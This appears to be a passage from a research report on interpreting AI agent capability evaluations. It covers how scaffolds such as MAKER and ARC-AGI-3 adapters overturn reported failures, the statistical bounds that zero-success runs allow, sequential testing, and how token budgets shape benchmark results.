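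The finding that these models fail on Towers of Hanoi at around eight or nine disks has held up, but it covers only whole solutions written in one reply without tools. The finding about supplied algorithms is solid for Towers of Hanoi but weaker for the checkers puzzle, where the model was given a trial-and-error search that left it most of the work. Neither result establishes a fundamental barrier, because the trial used only one very restrictive scaffold.

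### A million steps without an error

A scaffold can also get past the collapse without a code interpreter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the model no tools and changed how the scaffold divided the work. Their system, MAKER, solved Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small, non-reasoning model.

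MAKER makes fresh calls for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the position that results, and a program passes both on to the next step. The model never has to work from a long history, but it still makes mistakes. At an error rate of one step in 1,000, the chance of getting every step right is

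0.999^1,048,575 ≈ 10^−456.

To fix this, MAKER asks for each move several times and treats the answers as votes. It accepts an answer once that answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and, as a worst case, that all wrong votes agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer now wins. The new sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones than the original, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. Since this holds for every winning sequence,

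chance of a wrong decision ÷ chance of a right decision = ((1 − p)/p)^k.

With p = 0.999, small increases in k make an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10^−456 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of k = 3, which takes only about three times as many calls as k = 1. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. But the task must be split into small pieces. Two attempts at a million-move list would almost never match, so a vote on complete solutions could not pick a winner. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

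The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that every step is equally hard. The first check was encouraging, since GPT-4.1 mini ran through the same 10,000 random steps twice and got no step wrong both times. But in the full task, step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one, and so chose the same illegal move each time. Voting can't repair a mistake that most of the votes share. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time on some step, and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three cuts its chance of success on that step to about 23 percent, and one such step could ruin the entire run.

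MAKER reduces shared mistakes by discarding replies that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format. Roughly 10 percent of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, often because the reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding both kinds of reply barely changed the average error rate, but reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### How much of the work did the researchers do?

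Meyerson and colleagues supplied nearly all of the decomposition. They defined a step as a single move, and their prompt gave a complete procedure for choosing it: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. Anyone can solve the puzzle this way without planning ahead. The researchers also chose the model and the value of k by testing on steps whose correct answers they already knew, and their program rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

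The paper acknowledges that the model was given the procedure, to test execution separately from insight. It also reports that models often suggest the same procedure when they aren't given one. The model produced every move, so the scaffold did not simply print a stored answer. But the run provides very little evidence about whether a model could find a good decomposition by itself.

A smaller experiment in the same paper starts to address that question. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. However, multiplication has well-known decompositions, and most tasks that people want agents to do don't.

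Apple also supplied an algorithm, and the models it tested still collapsed, so MAKER's written procedure probably does not fully explain its success. Meyerson and colleagues measured single-step error rates for several models, including o3-mini, which had collapsed in Apple's trial. The rates hardly changed as the number of disks grew, whereas Claude's errors in Apple's trial became more frequent on larger puzzles. The most likely reason for the difference is that the models in Apple's trial had to keep track of a growing list of moves within one reply, although the two trials also worded the procedure differently. If so, the collapse is real, but the combination of model and scaffold causes it.

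### When the model changes too

The models that succeeded on Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing were from roughly the same generation as those that had failed. In other reversals the model also improved, so it is harder to tell how much the scaffold contributed.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reported that AI systems struggled "without significant external scaffolding" and attributed the gap partly to weak exploration and planning. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50 percent, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

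Memory was part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of changing the scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model itself. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from one call to the next, and the other compacted the history when it grew long. Together they tripled the score. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

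ARC Prize later tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories, much like OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores and total costs for several levels of reasoning effort:

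| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The model and effort setting are the same within each row, so the difference of 36 to 60 points comes from the scaffold. Extra spending can't explain it, because the runs with the adapter were cheaper. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike MAKER's prompt, which included instructions for solving the puzzle.

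*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in November, but only with a provider adapter. On the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If the standard harness changed little after March, better models account for most of the rise from 0.5 to 70.3 percent, and the adapter accounts for the last 30 points.

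The adapter would not necessarily add 30 points to every model's score. Tripling the best score from March would have given only 1.5 percent, and preserving a model's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is good. Running the March models again with their reasoning preserved would test this directly.

The March scores remain accurate for the models and scaffolds that ARC Prize tested. The explanation that came with them, weak exploration and planning, calls for more caution. Those weaknesses may well have been the main problem for the March models, but by September a model that looked mediocre at both on the standard harness could finish nearly every game once it kept its earlier reasoning.

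## What does a run of zero successes establish statistically?

Even when the model and the scaffold stay the same, a run of failures may be bad luck. An agent that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts will fail 60 times in a row about 30 percent of the time. So 60 failures can't show that an agent never succeeds, but they can be used to calculate an upper limit on its plausible success rate.

### The highest success rate that fits the failures

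Suppose that every run succeeds with the same probability p, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the team whose recursive loop failed in all 60 runs, this gives 4.9 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

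| Failures in a row (n) | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same problem arises in surgery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

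A low bound requires many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, calculates that bringing the bound below 0.1 percent takes at least 2,995 event-free trials. At 2 million tokens a run, the team would need about 6 billion tokens. No finite number of failures brings the bound to zero, so data can support the claim that p is below some small number but never the claim that p is exactly zero, as Chang (2026) argues in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*.

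The 95 percent confidence describes the method, not the probability that this loop's rate is below 4.9 percent. If the true rate were 4.9 percent or higher, 60 runs would all fail at most 5 percent of the time. The 4.9 percent is also an upper bound rather than a best guess, which would depend on what the team believed beforehand. If the team considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, its average estimate after 60 failures should be 1.6 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 0.8 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results, and that a cautious upper bound can mislead people who use it as an estimate in later calculations.

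### Sixty runs on twelve tasks

The team's 60 runs covered only 12 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to have the same result. How much this matters depends on whether the team wants to make a claim about those 12 tasks or about the wider population of similar tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for accuracy on test questions.

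The bound of 4.9 percent applies to the loop's average success rate on the 12 tasks themselves, provided that repeated runs on a task are independent. It holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because for any given average, 60 straight failures are most likely when all the tasks are equally hard, which the formula assumes. The team saw only five failures on each task, so the loop might solve any one of them as often as 45 percent of the time.

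A claim about the whole pool of tasks the team drew from is harder to support. In the extreme case, the loop either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. Four of the five runs on each task then add no information, so only 12 runs count and the upper bound on the success rate is 22 percent. This bound holds however strongly runs on the same task are correlated, as long as the team drew the tasks at random.

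Statisticians measure the agreement with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 1 if runs on the same task always agree, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different tasks. With m runs per task, N runs are worth about as much as

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by running agents up to 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty. With those values, the team's 60 runs would be worth about 27 or 15 independent runs, and the bound would be roughly 10 or 18 percent.

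These two bounds are only rough guides. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that the correction is exact for the precision of an average but not for a run of zeros. The team also can't estimate ρ from its own trial, because its 60 identical results contain no variation. It has to borrow a value from similar trials or accept the 22 percent bound.

That worst case is probably too pessimistic for most agents. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, five times in each of many configurations. In 42 percent of the configurations, the agent submitted an answer in time in some runs but not in others. Repeated runs therefore often differ, although this figure measures only whether the agent submitted an answer, not whether the answer was correct.

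The simplest remedy is to use more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, spreading them over as many tasks as possible gives the most precise estimate of average performance. If the team had drawn 60 tasks at random, run each once, and failed every time, it could have claimed an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the success rate for the whole pool. Repeated runs are more useful when the question is about a particular task.

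### Testing many scaffolds

Suppose the team tests 32 scaffolds with 60 independent runs each, and publishes an upper bound of 4.9 percent on the success rate of every scaffold that never succeeds. If all 32 actually succeed in 5 percent of runs, each has a 4.6 percent chance of failing every time. The chance that at least one fails every time is 78 percent, so the team would probably publish a false bound.

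The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, relies on the fact that the chance of making at least one error is no greater than the sum of the chances of each error. To keep the total at 5 percent, the team allows each scaffold an error of 0.05/32:

1 − (0.05/32)^(1/60) ≈ 10 percent.

The team can skip this correction if it decided in advance to make a single claim, that all 32 rates are below 4.9 percent, and to make it only if every run failed. The team would make that claim falsely only if some scaffold with a rate of at least 4.9 percent failed 60 times in a row, which has at most a 5 percent chance. Pooling all 1,920 failures gives a much lower upper bound, 0.16 percent, but it applies only to the average rate of the 32 scaffolds, and the best scaffold's rate could be well above it.

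### Why a low success rate can still matter

An agent that succeeds in 4.9 percent of attempts is not much use if it gets only one. With 100 independent attempts, though, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^100 ≈ 99 percent.

One success is enough for anyone who can recognise it, such as a programmer with a good test suite or an attacker who can see that a stolen password works.

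The 99 percent is a worst case consistent with the 60 failures, not a forecast. If the team initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is now 62 percent. With the Jeffreys prior, it is 39 percent, which is still too high to call the task impossible.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Bay and Yearick prove that when success rates vary, the formula for independent attempts gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one success. If an agent always solves 4.9 percent of tasks and never solves the others, 100 attempts are no better than one. Real models usually fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that the chance of failing every attempt on a single problem shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over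 many problems improves more slowly, as a power law, because the model has a very low success rate on some of them.

*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a test on very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that GPT-5 had not solved in earlier runs, and ran the model 100 more times on each. It solved none of them. These new failures put GPT-5's success rate below about 3 percent on any one problem and below 0.3 percent on average over the ten. The earlier failures can't count towards these bounds because Epoch AI used them to choose the problems. The result is good evidence that GPT-5 could not solve many more problems with a hundred more tries at each. But if its success rate on one problem were 3 percent, another 100 attempts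 would include at least one success about 95 percent of the time.

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but a billion requests after release will produce about 1,000 such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's probability of producing the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolates how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as had been tested, so testers can sometimes learn more from these small probabilities than from the fact that a test produced no dangerous answers.

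### Statistical power

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. If an agent succeeds in 5 percent of runs, 60 independent runs have a 95 percent chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance is 45 percent, and at 0.1 percent, 6 percent. Sixty failures in a row are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 5 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1 percent.

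Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the same point as a change in belief. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts. This cuts the odds that its harm rate is 1 percent rather than 0.5 percent by a factor of about 14. For rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the odds fall by only 23 percent. Adding prompts helps, but a better test can help much more. If an attack works 90 percent of the time on unsafe models and 10 percent of the time on safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. By the same reasoning, one failure in a scaffold that nearly always works when a model has the skill would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the skill than many failures in a poor scaffold.

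*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML workshop, 2026) treats a negative capability claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold p₀, assumes that the true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects this assumption only if it makes the results sufficiently improbable. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever claims that the capability is absent. The threshold should come from the decision that depends on the test. If a safety policy requires a success rate below 1 percent, 60 runs are too few to show that the rate is that low, because even with zero successes the test needs 299 runs.

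Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds their accompanying policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the capabilities. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, likewise labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion", rather than false, when the test was too small to support it.

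A negative trial should also be likely to reach its conclusion when that conclusion is true. Fifty-nine straight failures are enough to claim a success rate below 5 percent. But an agent whose true rate is 1 percent has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs, which would prevent the claim. Testers can make this less likely by planning a trial of 153 runs, which allows up to three successes while still keeping the risk of a false claim below 5 percent. The trial would then reach the correct conclusion about the 1 percent agent 93 percent of the time.

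### When can testers stop?

The testers must choose the size of such a trial before they see the results. Suppose they plan 59 runs, see a success, and extend the trial to 93 runs, allowing one success. If they see more than one, they extend it again to 124 runs and allow two. Each of these designs has an error rate of about 5 percent on its own, but an agent with a true success rate of 5 percent has about a 9 percent chance of passing at one of the three stages.

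Sequential tests let testers check the results after every run without this problem. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible success rates, here 1 percent and 5 percent. The testers divide the probability of the results so far at 1 percent by their probability at 5 percent. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

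The testers can claim a success rate below 5 percent as soon as the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate were 5 percent or more, the ratio would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting that high, however long the trial ran. Reaching 20 takes 73 straight failures, and each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. The testers give up on the claim if the ratio falls to a set lower limit.

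Seventy-three runs is more than the 59 needed in a fixed trial that allows no successes, but far fewer than the 153 in the design that allows three. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. This greatly reduces token use for agents that need millions of tokens per run. Testers who want a bound at every stage, instead of a test of one threshold, can use the confidence sequences Chang describes, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the testers stop.

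### Can tests cover every case?

All the bounds so far limit how often an agent succeeds. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) asked when a limited number of tests can establish something stronger. Average performance on a known distribution of tasks is the easy case, because random sampling is enough and the tester doesn't need to know how the system works. If the claim covers many unrelated settings, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of settings. It grows much more slowly if the settings overlap, because the same samples can be used for several settings.

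Claims about every instance of a rule-like task are different. An example is "this system adds any two numbers correctly". Wu and colleagues proved that black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the system's answers, cannot in general certify such a claim. Their theorem concerns logic circuits that take n bits of input, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The tester asks T questions and tries to estimate the number of wrong answers to within M. If T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of 2ⁿ, no strategy succeeds with probability two thirds on every circuit, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The proof has four steps:

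1. Toss a coin to choose between a perfect circuit and one that is wrong on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place.
2. The tester's questions hit the faulty block with probability at most T × (2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most one quarter.
3. If they miss it, both circuits give the same answers, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both. The true numbers of errors are 0 and 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both.
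4. The tester is therefore wrong with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than one third.

Limiting the size of the circuits doesn't help much. The faulty circuit can be small, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. For example, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible pairs of 20-bit numbers to add, and a tester who asked 2.7 billion questions could still miss a block of 101 wrong answers.

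Knowing more about the system can change this. Suppose the tester knows that the system computes a parity function, which reports whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would fail to detect a wrong one only about one time in a million.

The theorem limits what evaluators can establish and is not evidence against agents. One of the two circuits in the proof is perfect, but the tester cannot establish that it is. The same argument applies when the hidden block contains successes instead of errors. A tester who sees an agent fail on every case tried can bound how common successes are, but in general cannot certify that the agent would fail on every case.

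### From the scaffolds tried to all scaffolds

The same formula can be applied to scaffolds instead of runs if the team drew its scaffolds at random from a defined population. If all 32 then failed, the formula would give 1 − 0.05^(1/32), which suggests that fewer than about 9 percent of scaffolds in that population work. But testers choose designs they know how to build, often variations on one loop with similar prompts, so a shared weakness could cause all 32 failures. Later developers won't choose at random either, because they will be searching for a scaffold that works, and they need only one. This is partly why *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers can argue that a system is safe, recommends a large margin of safety when the argument is that the system lacks a capability.

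GPT-4o, for example, completed one kitchen recipe only with ReCAP and failed in all 50 runs with the other five scaffolds. If those failures were independent, the five scaffolds' average success rate was below 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound was valid but did not apply to ReCAP, which succeeded in most of its runs.

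## Does failure at one budget say anything about a larger one?

The team stopped all 60 of its failed runs at 2 million tokens, so its upper bound of 4.9 percent applies only to runs of that length. Statisticians would call these runs censored, because they show only that the agent had not succeeded by the time its budget ran out. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient leaves a study alive, since they know that the patient survived until then but not for how much longer.

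What the 60 failures imply about runs of 20 million tokens depends on how success comes about. Suppose that a long run is worth exactly ten fresh attempts of 2 million tokens each. The upper bound for the long run is then

1 − 0.05^(10/60) ≈ 39 percent.

Suppose instead that the work takes at least 5 million tokens, however well the agent does it. Every run at 2 million would then fail, but a run at 20 million might nearly always succeed. The 60 failures fit both cases equally well, so on their own they can't rule out a high success rate at the larger budget.

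To find out whether a failure persists at a larger budget, testers have to raise the budget and plot a capability curve of success rate against budget. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators should use these curves because a single score doesn't show how much performance depends on computation.

### Twelve models at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew capability curves. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They also reused results from a set of 71 short security exercises and from a single long one.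 That brought the total to 12 models, though no benchmark covered all of them.

Each model attempted each task five times. The scaffold was a single loop with three additions. It gave each run a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the security tasks, replaced earlier steps with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens, and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run.

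On the main benchmarks, the researchers ran the whole experiment under each of two kinds of feedback. In one, the scaffold replied to every submission with a message that the answer was saved. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. In both, a guard ended the run if a second model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

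The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the most that published evaluations typically allow to the amount used in the study. The last column covers only runs with feedback on correctness.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain (points) | Failed runs that used up their tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 39% |
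| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 8% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 1% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the comparison starts from typical budgets that were already large. For a lower range, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25 percent, without specifying whether this means percentage points. About 8 percent of the short security exercises were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of those took up to 50 million.

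Most of the failed runs in the table ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because they hit the token limit. This is better evidence that more tokens would not have helped, but it isn't conclusive, because the judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and may have been stricter in some subjects than in others. On TerminalBench, however, nearly four in ten failures might have become successes with a larger budget.

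### Has the curve flattened?

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve. To decide which curves had levelled off, the AISI researchers calculated how fast each was rising at the end:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

Growth counts as weak if it is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so a curve counts as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the short security exercises were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models flattened early while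 most of the newer ones kept improving.

A plateau in a small sample is weak evidence, though. The FrontierMath subset had only 12 tasks and 60 runs per model under each kind of feedback, so one late success would have added 1.7 points. A flat curve means the last doubling produced no new successes, which, by the formula for zero successes, is compatible with a true gain of almost 5 points.

A curve that is flat at zero is even harder to interpret, because it looks the same whether the agent will never succeed or only needs a larger budget. AISI's long security exercise would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. Recording only complete solutions and stopping at 20 million would have produced a flat line. The AISI researchers instead counted how many of the exercise's 32 steps each run completed, which shows progress long before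 the first full success. A similar count might be possible for the team's 12 tasks.

A curve can also flatten because a limit other than tokens ended the runs. Published results on SWE-Bench Pro use caps of 50 to 250 turns, which the AISI researchers convert to roughly 473,000 to 16 million tokens. A tester who allowed 10 million tokens but kept a 50-turn cap would probably see the curve flatten near half a million, just below the range where AISI measured large gains. Time limits have the same effect and also make the result depend on how fast the model's servers respond. Readers usually can't check for this. Of 61 published sources the AISI researchers examined, 69 percent gave no token budget, 77 percent gave no time limit and 93 percent gave no turn cap.

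Problems with context handling are harder to spot because the run continues. A simple loop resends its history at every turn, so if each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens and 200 turns use about 20 million. Quadrupling the budget therefore only doubles the number of turns. By turn 200, the history has reached 200,000 tokens, the smallest context limit among the models in AISI's study, and the scaffold has to discard something. Summaries limit the tokens used per turn, but an agent whose summary omits a failed approach may well use its remaining tokens trying it again.

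The budget an agent expects can also matter. METR (2026), a review of capability metrics, points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's. Agents 2 million tokens into a 20-million-token run may therefore have a different success rate from agents that know they have only 2 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, although it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

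### One long run or several short ones?

Testers can spend extra tokens on one longer run or on several separate runs. The AISI researchers compared the two by dividing the same total budget among one, two, five or ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full budget, ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark. The share of tasks solved rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench (where "solved" meant scoring above the median), but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

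So the plateau on HealthBench applied to one long run. The same number of tokens produced considerably better results when the researchers split them among separate attempts, provided that somebody could recognise the best answer.

Dividing the token budget among several runs works only if each run still gets enough tokens to finish. Ten short runs began to beat one long run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but not until 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

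*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, offers an explanation for why success across a whole benchmark rises smoothly, by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. On any one task, the number of tokens that successful runs need varies fairly little, so success is very unlikely below a certain budget and climbs steeply around it. If five tasks need about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, each doubling brings one more within reach, and the average rises steadily even though each task has a sharp threshold.

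If a task's threshold is 16 million tokens, a hundred runs at 2 million will almost certainly all fail, and the hundredth failure adds almost nothing to what the first few showed about longer runs.

Short runs can still be useful for comparing models. Jorgensen and colleagues found that statistical fits to 20 runs censored at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. But they also found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would be able to do, and a claim that a model cannot do a specific task requires that kind of prediction.

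### Long tasks run out of tokens first

The number of tokens a task needs is related to how long it would take a skilled person. AISI plotted the cheapest successful run that any agent had made on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 security exercises of its own. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0.

If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens. Under a cap of 2.5 million, an agent can finish that task, but it will run out of tokens on a two-hour task, which needs 4 million, even if it makes no mistakes. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the results can look as if the agent lacks the skill for tasks longer than about an hour.

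The fit is unsuitable for calculating the budget for a particular task. It covers only tasks that some agent solved within the token limit, and the absence of tasks that needed more probably makes the line too shallow. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than an exponent of 1.0 would allow.

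The time a person needs for a task is a rough guide to whether a model needs one million tokens or a hundred million, but not to whether it needs two million or four million. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated how difficult tasks are for models from the models' successes and failures, and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found only a modest link between expert time estimates and the tokens used on 500 programming problems, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7 percent of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The two results are compatible because nearly all of the 500 problems would take a person less than four hours, and over such a narrow range the differences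 between individual problems can easily hide the trend.

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can handle. AISI estimated this horizon for security tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 percent. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in the horizon was also about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

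These figures also suggest that some of the failures on long tasks at 50 million tokens had causes other than running out of tokens. When the budget rose 20-fold, the horizon grew only about 7-fold. Under the power law, it would have grown at least 20-fold if running out of tokens had been the only obstacle.

### When extra tokens buy little

HealthBench is the clearest case where a longer run barely helps. The models had no tools and no way to test an answer, whereas a coding agent can run its code and see whether it works. The AISI researchers think being able to check and revise answers matters more than the subject. They also acknowledge that the plateau might come from their scaffold or from the model that graded the answers.

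Coding agents can also spend many tokens without making progress. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of their 500 problems and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then stopped rising. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. This doesn't show that a higher cap is useless, because nobody assigned the expensive runs a larger budget. They were often expensive because the agent had got stuck.

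Feedback on correctness is another reason to be careful with large-budget results. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when the scaffold told it which answers were wrong, and 9 points without that feedback. People with hard questions usually have no one to tell them which answers are wrong. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because the study counted a run as correct if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Failures with feedback are more informative, however, because an agent that fails even when the scaffold rejects each wrong answer would be unlikely to do better without that help.

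The budget at which performance plateaus depends on the model. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, older models gained little from large budgets, and many plateaued quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that this is because early reasoning models stopped improving at about the largest amount of computation per task that they had used in training, while some newer ones keep improving well beyond it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models from every period still plateau, but that newer models do so at larger budgets.

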